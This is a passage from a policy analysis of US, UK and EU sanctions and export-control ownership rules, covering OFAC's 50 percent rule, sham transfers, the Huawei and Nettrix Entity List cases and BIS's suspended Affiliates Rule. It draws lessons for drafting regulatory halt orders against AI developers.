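OFAC also does not recognize an unlicensed transfer of a blocked interest if the property is in the United States or held by a US person. If the man had owned shares in an American developer, they would have been frozen on the day he was listed, and he could not have sold any of them without a license. Selling down to 49 percent therefore works mainly for people who hold foreign assets or who sell before they are listed.

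A drafter could use the same technique in a halt order. The order would attach to the model files, chips and accounts that the developer's group holds when it is issued. No later sale or reorganization would release them without the regulator's permission, so the developer would gain nothing by restructuring quickly. The technique would be less effective against a copy of the model already on a server abroad.

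### Sham transactions

OFAC's advisory *Guidance on Sham Transactions and Sanctions Evasion* (March 31, 2026) defines a sham transaction as one in which a blocked person gives up property on paper while keeping an interest in it. Such a transfer does not end the interest, so the property remains blocked whatever percentage appears in the share register. The advisory does not have the force of law, but it explains how OFAC reads the rules it enforces.

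OFAC lists seven red flags:

- The terms make no commercial sense, for example because the buyer paid too little.
- The buyer is a relative or close associate of the blocked person.
- The transfer has no clear business purpose, or the buyer knows nothing about the business.
- The ownership structure is needlessly complex and runs through places with weak supervision or little connection to the property.
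- The blocked person still uses or manages the property, or helps decide what happens to it.
- The transfer took place shortly before or after the designation.
- The people involved give evasive answers about the blocked person's role.

No single flag or combination of flags decides the matter. The Rotenberg sale would have raised at least two, since the buyer was the son of one seller and the nephew of the other, and the sale came within months of the listing. Interfax-Ukraine reported that Timchenko sold two companies, Airfix Aviation and IPP Oil Products, one day before the United States sanctioned him in March 2014. OFAC listed both companies in July 2015.

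One of OFAC's examples closely resembles the first move an AI developer could make to evade a suspension order. After OFAC designated a company for drug trafficking, someone reincorporated it under another name, with new owners who held the shares in name only, and the business continued. Neither searching the SDN List nor adding up the registered owners' percentages would have identified the new company. OFAC's approach still covers it because the old company's interest in the business never ended. To recognize the new company, suppliers would have to notice that it had the same staff, premises and customers.

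Ownership is harder to trace through family trusts and foundations. The Russian businessman Vladimir Potanin transferred a Cypriot company, Sentimare, to four foundations in Liechtenstein, each benefiting one of his four minor children. OFAC concluded that he had kept an interest, and it stopped the foundations' money from moving through US banks. The United States then designated Sentimare and the foundations in June 2024, a year and a half after it listed Potanin.

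#### Heritage Trust and the firms that dealt with it

Heritage Trust, formed in Delaware in July 2017, is the largest case in the advisory. OFAC listed the Russian billionaire Suleiman Kerimov in April 2018, and in June 2022 it notified the trust, which then held about $1.3 billion, that its property was blocked. According to OFAC, Kerimov kept an interest in the trust and hid behind layers of shell companies and people acting for him, who, according to the U.S. Treasury Department (2022), included a network of relatives. OFAC says its notice stopped the trust from selling everything and moving the money abroad. Export Compliance Daily's *OFAC Wrongly Accused US Trust of Aiding Sanctioned Russian Oligarch, Lawsuit Says* (2025) reports that a plaintiff named Kerimova disputes OFAC's account in federal court, alleging that OFAC falsely claimed the trust was formed to hold and manage Kerimov's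 US assets.

OFAC later penalized people who had done business with the trust's companies. GVA Capital is a San Francisco venture capital firm that invests in AI, among other fields. According to OFAC's enforcement release (2025), the firm's managers visited Kerimov's estate in France in 2016 and persuaded him to put $20 million into an American company. The money came through a Guernsey partnership, Prosperity Investments. After the listing, GVA received a legal opinion that Prosperity was not blocked, because no listed person nominally owned half of it. The opinion included a warning that no sale of the shares could involve Kerimov, even indirectly.

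GVA nevertheless kept working through Kerimov's nephew, whom it knew to be his representative. Between 2018 and 2021, it transferred the investment from one of the trust's companies to another, tried twice to sell it and prepared to distribute the shares. OFAC imposed the statutory maximum penalty of $215,988,868, including about $2 million for answering a subpoena 28 months late.

IPI Partners, a Chicago private equity firm, buys, builds and operates data centers. In 2017 and 2018, another of the trust's companies, Definition Services, committed $50 million to IPI's fund. After the listing, IPI did much of what a careful firm would do. It hired a sanctions lawyer, who applied the 50 percent test and concluded that IPI had no duty to freeze the account. It also checked the names in its documents against the SDN List, found no match, and obtained a written assurance that Kerimov was not affiliated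 with the investor.

But a senior member of IPI's investment committee had met Kerimov at his estate and knew that the nephew represented him, and IPI never told its lawyer this. OFAC (2025) counted 51 dealings in Kerimov's property over four years, most of them payments to or from the investor. IPI settled for $11,485,352. According to Paul, Weiss, a lawyer and former US official who had managed a listed man's family trust settled separately for $1,092,000.

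### Whether 50 percent is still a bright line

The law firm Davis Polk objects that OFAC has eroded a clear rule without admitting it. For years, companies understood that an entity was not automatically blocked if listed persons owned less than half of it, even if a listed person controlled it. OFAC had warned about sham sales before, but Davis Polk took that warning to concern sellers who secretly kept their shares. The advisory refers to interests of any kind, including the ability to direct how a company uses its assets. It might cover a company in which the listed person never owned half. The firm sees no principle that would keep this exception from overriding the rule, and it points out that many red flags have innocent explanations. For example, wealthy people put money in trust for their children, and an owner who wants to save a company from sanctions will naturally sell around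 the time of the listing.

OFAC maintains that its rules have always defined "interest" by practical and economic realities, not legal form. Its 2008 and 2014 guidance gives this some support, since both versions say that blocking covers interests "of any nature whatsoever, direct or indirect" before they set out the 50 percent test. On this reading, the test identifies companies whose property is all blocked, but a listed person can also have an interest in a particular asset of a company that is below 50 percent. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Beyond the 50 Percent Rule* (2026) reads the IPI settlement the same way. Jenner & Block's *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule* calls the rule "a floor, not a ceiling" for a company's checks.

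The cases should alarm an ordinary supplier less than the advisory alone would. GVA and IPI had both met Kerimov in person and dealt with his nephew. Davis Polk stresses that the firms relied on legal advice based on the published rule, but GVA ignored part of the advice it received and IPI's lawyer did not have the facts. OFAC also limits the red-flag review to situations where information suggests that a blocked person once had a documented interest in the property, and it accepts a sale between strangers at market value in a competitive market as evidence of a real transfer. Neither the cases nor these statements from OFAC establish how much checking is enough when the buyer is a blocked person's cousin and the price looks fair.

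A halt order could keep both tests but apply them to different people. A cloud provider that knows nothing about a customer's past could rely on the ownership percentage. Anyone who knows, or has good reason to know, that the halted developer still controls the customer would lose that protection. The developer and its investors could not rely on the percentage at all, because they already know who makes the decisions.

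### Control tests in Britain and the European Union

British and EU sanctions extend to companies that a listed person owns or controls. The EU's criteria for control include the power to appoint most of the board, a right to use the company's assets and the ability to exercise a dominant influence in practice. If the listed person meets any of these criteria, EU authorities presume that money paid to the company benefits that person, but the company can try to prove otherwise. A sale that leaves the old owner in charge therefore doesn't free a company from sanctions as easily in the EU as it can under the American rule.

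The British test is broader still. Clyde & Co's *Calling the shots* (2023) discusses the key provision, regulation 7(4) of the Russia sanctions regulations. The regulation covers a company if it is reasonable to expect that the listed person could, if he chose, get its affairs conducted as he wished, by whatever means.

In October 2023, the Court of Appeal considered how broadly to read those words in *Mints v PJSC National Bank Trust*. Two Russian banks had sued Boris Mints and others in London over an alleged conspiracy to enter into uncommercial transactions. The defendants asked the court to pause the case because of sanctions. One of the banks, National Bank Trust, was not on the British list, but Russia's central bank owned 99 percent of it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Interpretation of "Control" in UK-Russia Sanctions* (2023), the defendants argued that two listed people, President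 Putin and Elvira Nabiullina, the head of the central bank, controlled National Bank Trust through their offices.

The Court of Appeal agreed that political office can amount to control. A lower court had treated control as a supplement to ownership that did not extend to public office. The Court of Appeal rejected that limit and asked who "calls the shots", according to Debevoise & Plimpton's *New Decision on UK Sanctions "Ownership and Control" Test* (2023). The court accepted that, on this reading, Putin might control every company in Russia, and the asset freeze would then apply to all of them. WilmerHale's *Court Judgment Regarding Scope of the Ownership and Control Test* (2023) notes that this part of the judgment is not binding. The British government responded that it does not presume that Putin controls a private company merely because it is based in Russia.

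The same wording in an AI halt order could cover companies that nobody meant to stop. Suppose a cloud company owns 30 percent of Tarn Models, supplies all its chips and could shut it down by ending the contract. It is reasonable to expect that the cloud company would get its way on most important questions if it insisted. If the order bound every company under the same control as Tarn Models, it might extend to the cloud company's other subsidiaries, including AI developers with no connection to the halted system. A 50 percent ownership threshold would exclude them, but it would also exclude a founder who had reduced their stake to 49 percent and still ran the company.

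## Huawei and the Entity List: naming affiliates one by one

In May 2019, BIS restricted exports to Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones. The Entity List had no equivalent of OFAC's 50 percent rule, so BIS had to name Huawei's affiliates individually. It named 68 on the first day and 84 more over the next 15 months.

### The parts of an entry

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which BIS listed in March 2025 for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defense purposes, has a typical entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) gives these details:

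- Country: China
- Name and aliases: the full name, "BAAI", "Zhiyuan" and two longer variants
- Addresses: two in the Haidian District of Beijing
- License requirement: all items subject to the EAR, including certain foreign-made ones
- License review policy: presumption of denial
- Citation: the Federal Register notice of March 28, 2025

"All items" includes ordinary goods. In The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*, export controls lawyer Kevin Wolf gave the example of a toothbrush made in or shipped from the United States. Other entries cover only some items.

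Unlike many OFAC entries, this one has no company registration number, so exporters have to rely on names and addresses, which can be hard to translate. The entry for Inspur Electronic Information Industry, a Chinese server maker, has eight aliases and 19 addresses. Three of the addresses are in Jinan, at No. 1036 Inspur Road, No. 1036 Wave Road and No. 1036 Langchao Road. They are probably the same place, since Langchao is Inspur's Chinese name and means "wave".

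A listed company stays under the restrictions wherever it moves. If a customer's name or address nearly matches an entry, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016) advise the exporter to compare other details, such as officers and line of business.

### Getting on the list and getting off

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. The Commerce Department chairs it, with members from the State, Defense and Energy Departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee votes within 30 days after the chair circulates a proposal, unless the members unanimously agree to wait. A department that disagrees with the result can appeal to two higher bodies and finally to the President.

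The committee does not need to show that a party has violated an export rule, and it can also list those who act on the party's behalf. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License requirements that apply to entities acting or at significant risk* even allows a listing based on risks outside the party's control, such as when a foreign government prevents US officials from checking where goods went. BIS may not use this provision against US persons, so it could not list an American AI developer. Its Huawei notices name only non-US affiliates.

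A listed party can request removal in writing, with reasons and supporting documents. The committee must review the request within 30 days of receiving it, but BIS first conducts its own review, which can take longer than that. The restrictions remain in force until the committee agrees unanimously and BIS publishes the removal. If the committee refuses, a department that supports removal can escalate the decision to more senior officials, but the party has no administrative appeal. A halt order with the same procedure would let one cautious department keep a developer shut down unless more senior officials intervened.

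### Resellers abroad

The license requirement also applies to resellers in other countries, because the EAR cover reexports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, as well as exports from the United States. A distributor in Singapore that sells an American server to Huawei in Shenzhen needs a BIS license, and so does a Chinese distributor that sells it to Huawei within China. US jurisdiction depends on the item rather than the distributor's nationality, though nationality affects how easily American officials can enforce the rule.

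The sender needs a license if a listed party is the buyer, the recipient, the end user or even just the freight forwarder. Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Expands Entity List Controls to All Unlisted Foreign Affiliates* explains that this duty applies whether or not the sender knew about the restriction.

A halt order could likewise bind anyone who passes on a copy of the halted model. But someone has to ship a server, while a distributor can send a model file abroad in minutes and keep the original.

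### From 68 affiliates to 152

BIS published three notices about Huawei's affiliates:

| Effective date | Affiliates added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| May 16, 2019 | 68 | 68 |
| August 19, 2019 | 46 | 114 |
| August 17, 2020 | 38 | 152 |

Together with Huawei itself, that makes 153 companies and other bodies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) based the original listing on a federal indictment, which charged that Huawei had exported goods, technology and banking services from the United States to Iran without a license and had conspired with an Iranian affiliate to deceive OFAC. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), the 68 affiliates posed a significant risk "due to their relationship with Huawei", which would otherwise try to use them to evade the restrictions. BIS did not accuse each affiliate of taking part in the alleged conduct. A law on halt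 orders could allow the same reasoning, letting officials name a developer's sister companies on the first day without waiting for each one to break a rule.

The first 68 affiliates that BIS listed were in 26 destinations. Some had names that a search for "Huawei" would have missed, such as Shanghai Mossel Trade, Xunwei Technologies in Taiwan, and Proven Glory and Proven Honour in the British Virgin Islands. Naming them helped suppliers, who might not otherwise have connected these companies with Huawei. Other entries were vague. For example, BIS gave the German subsidiary's address only as "Germany".

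In August 2019, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added more foreign subsidiaries, from Argentina to Thailand, and several Chinese research institutes. It listed 19 of the 46 new names under Huawei's own entry and moved three existing affiliates there so that exporters could identify them more easily, according to its *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List and Revision of Entries* (2019).

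The 38 Huawei affiliates added in August 2020 included 22 cloud computing businesses, in places from Beijing to Peru. Until then, an American supplier could sell ordinary servers to a separately incorporated Huawei cloud company without an Entity List license, as long as the servers were not really for a listed company. For an AI regulator, the cloud company might matter more than the parent, because it has the computing power.

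#### The temporary licenses

Many of Huawei's customers could not replace its equipment at once. Days after the listing, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2019) issued a temporary general license, which had to name the 68 affiliates again. The license let suppliers keep existing networks running, support phones already in use and work with Huawei on security flaws. It applied to networks and devices from before May 16, 2019, so customers could not use it to expand. The bureau extended it for a few months at a time until August 2020.

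The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) describes the 25 public comments the agency received on whether to continue the license. Companies and trade associations wanted more time, and rural carriers reported Huawei equipment in as many as a quarter of their networks. Individual commenters, many of them anonymous, wanted the license to end immediately. BIS agreed that short extensions had burdened industry and government. It let most of the license expire but made the exception for security research permanent, because millions of phones would otherwise have gone without security updates.

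Halting an AI system could raise similar problems. A company that had used the system to write software might still need to report and repair flaws in that software, and the AI developer would probably know most about them. A narrow, permanent exception for this work would be safer than repeatedly extending permission to run the whole system.

#### Chips made abroad

Naming affiliates had little effect on chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, because many foreign-made goods are not subject to the EAR. On May 15, 2020, BIS added a footnote to the Huawei entries that extended the license requirement to certain items that foreign companies made directly from American technology or software, or in plants that depended on American technology. At first, the footnote covered only items that Huawei had designed or produced, so Huawei could still buy chips that other companies had designed.

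BIS removed that limit in August 2020. A chip from such a plant now needs a license, whoever designed it, if the seller knows that it will go into something a listed Huawei company makes, buys or orders, or that a listed Huawei company is a party to the sale. Wilbur Ross, then Commerce Secretary, explained that Huawei had been working through third parties to obtain American technology (Commerce Department, 2020). Some companies asked how they could investigate their customers' supply chains in such depth, and BIS referred them to its definition of knowledge and its guidance on checking customers.

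The footnote extends control to more goods but not to more companies, so a foreign factory could still supply an unlisted Huawei affiliate unless it knew the chips would end up with a listed one. BIS has since added similar footnotes to other entries, including the entry for the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence.

### When a subsidiary is not on the list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept adding names because a listing did not extend to legally distinct subsidiaries, even wholly owned ones, or to the listed company's parent and sister companies. BIS adopted a 50 percent ownership test in September 2025, suspended it that November, and has extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The older approach of naming each affiliate applies again for now.

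An unlisted subsidiary of a listed company is still a red flag. BIS encourages suppliers to make sure that the subsidiary is a separate company and that the goods are not ultimately for the listed company. A subsidiary that acts as a front for a listed company is probably violating the rules against aiding an illegal export, and a front with no ownership connection may be violating them too. Suppliers who remain unsure can ask BIS for an advisory opinion.

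BIS can also warn suppliers individually. It sends a company what exporters call an is-informed letter to say that the company now needs a license to sell to a particular customer, for example because the customer may be a front for a listed company. BIS can give the warning orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. This is much faster than adding a name to the list, but it binds only the suppliers who receive the warning. A regulator could use such letters to tell the largest cloud providers about a halted developer's new company on the day it discovers the company, and publish the name later.

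### Two ways out: Honor and Nettrix

On November 17, 2020, three months after BIS tightened the chip rules, Huawei announced that it was selling its Honor phone business. The buyer, Shenzhen Zhixin New Information Technology, was a new company that more than 30 of Honor's agents and dealers had helped to set up. Huawei said it would keep no shares and take no part in management. In January 2021, Honor announced agreements with suppliers that included Intel, Qualcomm and Microsoft.

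BIS had not named Honor among the 152 affiliates, and officials disagreed about whether to list it after the sale. The Washington Post reported in September 2021 that staff from the Defense and Energy Departments favored listing it, while staff from Commerce and State opposed it. The committee's rules require a majority, so a two-to-two split goes to the next level.

If the purpose of the listing was to deny technology to Huawei, a genuine sale of Honor was arguably a success, because Huawei lost the business. A similar sale would defeat a halt order, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous after its developer sold it to distributors and kept no shares. A halt order therefore has to bind whoever acquires the model, even in an honest sale at a fair price.

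In June 2019, BIS listed Sugon, which built supercomputers for the Chinese military. A month later, Sugon sold its 30 percent stake in the server manufacturer Suma to a firm whose legal representative was a longtime Sugon executive. Asia Times reported in August 2024 that in December 2019, the Sugon vice president Qin Xiaoning led about 200 former employees to form Nettrix, a Chinese server maker, so that they could keep buying American processors.

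By the end of 2022, Nettrix had partnered with more than a hundred suppliers, including Intel and Nvidia. In 2023 it was China's third-largest supplier of servers with graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. The New York Times reported on August 4, 2024, that its executives still shared a complex with Sugon and that it had sold servers to several of the same organizations. Nettrix denied helping Sugon bypass the sanctions. Sugon had told investors that it did business with Nettrix but had no shareholding ties to it.

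BIS listed Nettrix and Suma on March 25, 2025, five years and nine months after it listed Sugon and five years and three months after Nettrix was founded. That is a long time in AI, since GPT-3 had not come out when the company started. OFAC, by contrast, listed Aeza's front company Hypercore about four and a half months after its founding, though security researchers had spotted it within weeks.

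Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary until January 2025, blamed limited resources and put BIS's annual budget at $191 million. The newsletter Sinocism's *US closes some tech export control* questions why she and BIS had left known loopholes open. Some of the evidence was public, including a Sugon marketing brochure that mentioned Nettrix in 2021. BIS acted within eight months of the article in The New York Times.

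An ownership test might not have helped, because Nettrix has never disclosed its shareholders. In its notice, BIS instead cited conduct: the work that Nettrix and the other newly listed entities had done on China's fastest supercomputers, and the "significant manufacturing capabilities" they had provided to Sugon.

### Inspur and its subsidiaries

BIS added Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, to the Entity List on March 2, 2023, but named none of the subsidiaries that made and sold its servers. American chip companies then tried to work out whether they had to stop supplying those subsidiaries, according to Reuters' *US adds dozens of Chinese entities to export blacklist, including Inspur units*. BIS named six of them on March 25, 2025. Unlike Nettrix, these subsidiaries were not hidden. Inspur Electronic Information Industry, for example, trades on the Shenzhen stock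 exchange and publishes annual reports.

Inspur's American subsidiary was not among the six. In August 2023, five months after the group's listing, an Inspur financial report referred to the subsidiary as Aivres Systems instead of Inspur Systems, according to a September 2026 report by Asia Times. The annual report published the following April no longer mentioned the subsidiary. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Inspur held 33 percent of Aivres. Aivres is based in California and has exported billions of dollars' worth of servers to Southeast Asia. BIS may not list US persons, so it probably could not have added Aivres.

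Other companies have appeared since. Changkuai, which advertises itself as an Nvidia partner founded in 2023, uses an internet registration number that belongs to Hygon, a chip company on the Entity List. Its patent applications name the same three people as patents from Sugon and Nettrix, according to The Wire China. Another partner, Rithmax, gave Chinese regulators phone numbers that Inspur subsidiaries also use, and at least 22 of the inventors on its patents share names with inventors at one of those subsidiaries.

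None of this proves that either company is a front. People change jobs, and The Wire China traces Rithmax's ownership to funds of the Xiamen city government, not to Inspur. Still, such overlaps are easier to find than hidden shareholders. A halt order could require any company that shares key researchers, model files or premises with a halted developer to suspend its training runs until it explains the connection.

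### Addresses without names

In 2024, BIS began listing addresses alone to try to cover new companies before it knew their names. The first such entries, on June 12, were for eight Hong Kong addresses that BIS associated with significant shipments of sensitive goods to Russia (Akin Gump, 2024). *Hong Kong Addresses Added to Entity List* (Heinichen and Dulberg, 2024) describes the targets as shell companies with multiple corporate identities. BIS listed further addresses in August, and *Additions and Revisions of Entities to the Entity List* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) records four more in November.

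Listing an address works against someone who registers one shell company after another from the same office, because each new company is restricted from the day it opens. BIS also tells exporters to ignore small differences in an address, so "Suite 3, 4/F" matches "Room 03, 4th Floor". An exporter who cannot confidently rule out a match should assume there is one. But a shell company with no staff or equipment can easily avoid the restriction by renting a mailbox at another address.

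Much of the burden of listing an address falls on honest tenants. A small electronics trader in a listed building needs a license for goods that its competitor next door can buy freely, even if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not found that the trader did anything wrong. For the addresses listed in August, the license requirement covers items on the Commerce Control List and a further list of goods, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial (BIS, 2024).

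The trader also depends on the landlord to get the address off the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets the owner or operator of an address request removal, and the rule does not mention tenants. BIS may agree if someone has taken measures such as teaching the companies there about export rules or screening clients effectively. This gives landlords and office-service firms a reason to check whom they rent to, which would be very hard for BIS to do from Washington.

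Addresses might work better in a halt order than they do in export control. A large data center can't quickly move to a new address, because it needs a building, cooling and a power connection that may have taken years to get. If officials knew that a halted model was running in a particular data center but not which customer was running it, they could restrict the whole site, but a large cloud data center may have thousands of customers. A narrower order could require the operator to identify the customers using large groups of AI chips and suspend only those it could not clear, so that a hospital's records, for example, stayed online during the search.

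## The Affiliates Rule: a 50 percent test for the Entity List, adopted and then suspended

On September 29, 2025, BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions beyond the parties named on it to any foreign company in which listed parties own half or more. OFAC had long applied a similar test to frozen property. The rule was in force for six weeks before BIS suspended it as part of a trade deal with China.

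### What the rule covers

BIS issued an interim final rule, which took effect immediately, with public comment to follow. The Federal Register text applies the ownership test to the Entity List and the Military End-User List, a separate BIS list that restricts sales of certain sensitive items. It also covers part of the SDN List, mainly people sanctioned over Russia and Belarus, terrorism, weapons proliferation, and drug trafficking or organized crime.

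The rule does not cover the Unverified List, which names recipients whose goods BIS could not check. Their subsidiaries may not have the same problem. BIS also left out people under denial orders, which take away export privileges, because it can already extend those orders to related persons after giving them notice and a chance to respond. Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) adds that the rule does not apply to companies whose owners appear only on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies.

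The rule adds together the stakes of all listed owners, including owners on different lists. In the table, A and B are on the Entity List. Exporting any item to A requires a license, and applications face a presumption of denial. Exporting to B requires a license only for items on the Commerce Control List, and applications are reviewed case by case. M is on the Military End-User List, and C is an unlisted foreign company.

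| Who owns C | Is C restricted? | Whose requirements apply to C |
|---|---|---|
| A owns 35 percent, B owns 15 percent | Yes | A's |
| A owns 15 percent, B owns 35 percent | Yes | A's |
| M owns 45 percent, A owns 10 percent | Yes | A's |
| A owns 49 percent | No | Nobody's, but the exporter must check that the goods are not for A |
| A owns an unknown percentage | Yes, unless the exporter resolves the doubt | A's |

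Once C is restricted, any foreign company it owns at least half of is restricted too, as under OFAC's method. The Wire China described a borderline case in July 2025, in which the listed chipmaker SMIC owned 49.5 percent of an investment firm, UNIC Capital. Another listed company, Wise Road, owned 12.6 percent of UNIC's other major shareholder, Tsinghua Unigroup. Multiplying Wise Road's stake by Unigroup's stake in UNIC and adding SMIC's share brought listed ownership of UNIC to 55.7 percent. Under the method BIS adopted two months later, Wise Road's stake would count only if listed parties together owned at least half of Unigroup. Otherwise, listed ownership of UNIC would be 49.5 percent, just below the threshold.

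BIS holds a restricted company to the strictest requirement that applies to any of its listed owners, however small that owner's stake. This is stricter than OFAC's practice, which generally adds together only sanctions of the same type, according to Cleary Trade Watch. If listed parties own half of a company and a Huawei affiliate holds even a small stake in it, the special controls on foreign-made chips for Huawei can apply to the whole company. A strictly controlled owner therefore gains nothing by bringing in a partner with a milder listing. But suppliers have to trace a restricted company's small shareholders as well as its large ones.

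Several kinds of affiliate are exempt:

- US companies, even if a listed company owns all of them.
- Parents and sister companies of a listed company, unless listed parties own half of them too.
- Companies whose only link to the list is an owner at a listed address, if BIS has not named that owner.
- Companies whose owners are military end users that BIS has not listed.
- Companies that the End-User Review Committee excludes by name in the owner's entry.

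BIS also issued a license, valid for about 60 days, that allowed sales to affiliates in certain allied and partner countries and to some joint ventures with companies based in those countries or the United States.

Before September 2025, a subsidiary was unrestricted unless a majority of the committee's departments voted to list it. Under the Affiliates Rule, it is restricted by default, and the last exemption in the list requires the departments to agree unanimously to modify its owner's entry. BIS expected about 35 requests for such changes a year. A halt order with the same default would stop a developer's harmless subsidiaries along with the dangerous ones, so the regulator would need a fast way to release the harmless ones.

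### Unknown percentages and minority stakes

The Affiliates Rule added Red Flag 29 to BIS's numbered list of warning signs for exporters. An exporter who knows that a foreign customer has a listed owner must find out how much of the customer that owner holds. If the exporter cannot, it must get a license before shipping, unless a license exception applies. The application must name the listed owner, describe the search and explain why it failed. If BIS then finds that listed parties own less than half of the customer, it returns the application with a note that no license is necessary.

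Red Flag 29 requires an exporter to stop while a listed person's share of a foreign company is unknown. As the rule is worded, shipping without a license could be a violation even if the share later proved to be small. OFAC has no equivalent requirement, so a bank that can't establish the share may go ahead at its own risk. If the share turns out to be 60 percent, the bank is liable even though it didn't know. If it is 30 percent, the bank has not broken the 50 percent rule.

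This puts the burden of secrecy on the customer, who can usually end the delay by producing a share register. But Red Flag 29 applies only when the exporter knows of a listed owner, which gives a company a reason to hide that owner completely. The server maker Nettrix, which never disclosed its shareholders, might not have triggered it. Exporters who know of no listed owner are still strictly liable, as under OFAC's rules, if listed parties turn out to own half of the customer. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adds New FAQs to Clarify Affiliates Rule* criticizes BIS for not explaining how thoroughly these exporters must search for listed owners, or what BIS would do with an application if it could not determine the ownership percentage either.

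Like OFAC's rule, the Affiliates Rule does not restrict a company merely because a listed party holds a minority stake in it or controls it without owning it. But a significant minority stake, a shared director or another sign of control is a red flag, and the exporter must then check that the goods will not end up with the listed party. The committee can still list such a company by name.

### Selling down to 49 percent

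Suppose a fictional Chinese AI developer, Corrie Group, is on the Entity List and owns exactly 50 percent of Corrie Cloud. An unlisted investor owns the other half. Corrie Cloud owns 60 percent of a data center company in Malaysia. When the Affiliates Rule is in force, an American chip supplier needs a license to sell to Corrie Cloud or the Malaysian company, on the same terms as for Corrie Group.

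Corrie Group now sells 1 percent of Corrie Cloud to the investor. Corrie Cloud and the Malaysian company are no longer restricted, although Corrie Group may still choose the managers of both. A supplier who sees a reliable share register can treat the 49 percent stake as a warning, check who will use the chips, and ship them if the answer is satisfactory. A supplier who knows about Corrie Group's stake but can't confirm its size still needs a license. If a second listed company buys 1 percent from the investor, both subsidiaries are restricted again.

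BIS has fewer ways than OFAC to undo a sale of this kind. OFAC can argue that a blocked person kept an interest in property after a sham transfer, and anything already frozen stays frozen. BIS modeled its guidance on OFAC's but left out the parts about property, because export controls concern where goods go. If Corrie Group secretly kept its 1 percent, BIS could show that the sale never happened. If the sale was real, BIS would have to list Corrie Cloud by name or show that it was acting as a front.

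Kharon, a company that sells ownership research, found that the British businessman Graham Avery transferred his full ownership of a company to a relative and a close associate two days after BIS announced the rule. BIS had listed Avery in 2020 over an alleged scheme to buy helicopters for an Iranian military user, and he has denied knowing of any such scheme. He had also moved other companies to relatives in earlier years, so the timing proves little about his reasons.

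### How many companies the rule added

The most detailed published estimate comes from WireScreen (2025), which used its own map of Chinese corporate ownership as of October 18, 2025, to identify companies in which listed or sanctioned parties held half or more. It counted more than 20,000 Chinese entities. About 1,300 China-related parties were on the Entity List at the time, so by this estimate the rule multiplied the number of restricted Chinese companies by more than fifteen.

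WireScreen has a commercial interest in the rule because it sells ownership data to the compliance departments that the rule would worry. Its total includes companies that have closed or lost their registration, and only about a third of the listed companies had an active subsidiary above the threshold. However, the count leaves out Russia and every other country. Kharon, which has a similar commercial interest, estimated before the rule came out that a 50 percent test would add "many thousands" of companies in nearly 100 jurisdictions to the 3,396 parties then on the list.

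BIS expected only 245 more license applications a year, about one for every 80 Chinese entities that WireScreen counted. Many of those entities probably do not buy items covered by the EAR. Exporters may also drop a customer instead of applying for a license, because BIS usually applies a presumption of denial.

### Whether BIS could keep pace without it

BIS argued that listing affiliates one by one had failed because officials had to spend time finding each new company and then issue a new rule to list it. In BIS's *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025), Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary in charge of BIS, described the change as closing loopholes.

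Companies on the Entity List have had new subsidiaries that the list did not name. BIS listed SMIC and ten of its subsidiaries in December 2020, and two more subsidiaries later. According to The Wire China, two unlisted subsidiaries with a combined registered capital of $10.5 billion were founded after the first listing, and a third, with $5 billion, was founded days before it. Kharon found the same pattern at Shanghai Biren, an AI chip designer that BIS listed with more than half a dozen subsidiaries in October 2023. Two Biren subsidiaries founded afterwards escaped the restrictions. An ownership test would cover such companies from their first day, with no action by BIS.

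The Affiliates Rule would not cover every replacement company. In July 2021, BIS listed Beijing E-Science and one of its managers but not its chairman and majority owner, Minxian Kong. Seven days later, Kong founded Microblox, a company he wholly owns that shares E-Science's address and line of business. Kharon considers Microblox a possible channel for restricted goods but does not show that any passed through it. The rule would not cover Microblox because Kong is not on the Entity List.

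The rule also covers companies that nobody suspects, such as two private schools owned by SMIC. The schools were founded for its employees' children but now take outside pupils and teach American Advanced Placement courses. Matthew Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under President Biden, found it frustrating that listed companies could easily set up unlisted subsidiaries. But he also said the real argument against a 50 percent rule was that one division of a company may pose a danger while another does not.

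Exporters objected mainly to the work of tracing ownership, since the government's combined screening list no longer showed everyone they had to avoid. JD Supra's *Understanding BIS’s Affiliates Rule and Compliance Implications* maintains that exporters could comply only by tracing a foreign customer's ownership up to the ultimate owners, and in some countries those records are closed or unreliable. Thea Kendler, another former BIS official, told The Wire China that the government was pushing its own job onto companies that weren't ready for it.

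BIS answered that exporters already did this research for OFAC. That answer is fair for a large American bank or chipmaker but weaker for a distributor in Singapore that needs a BIS license to resell American servers and may have little experience with OFAC's rules. An AI regulator could reduce the work by requiring the halted developer to file a list of its affiliates, then publishing that list for suppliers. It could keep the ownership test for companies the developer left out.

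### The trade with China

China introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly widened them in October, soon after the Affiliates Rule took effect, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The timing suggests retaliation, though China and the United States were in several other trade disputes at the time.

On October 30, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced in a television interview that the United States would suspend the rule for a year. ArentFox Schiff noted that the announcement did not come from BIS, the agency that wrote the rule. In exchange for the suspension, according to Dibble, China suspended its licensing regime for rare earth exports.

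BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) took effect on November 10. It restored the old text of the regulations and set the Affiliates Rule to return automatically a year later. BIS did not consider the public comments on the rule, including objections about cost and opaque records, before suspending it.

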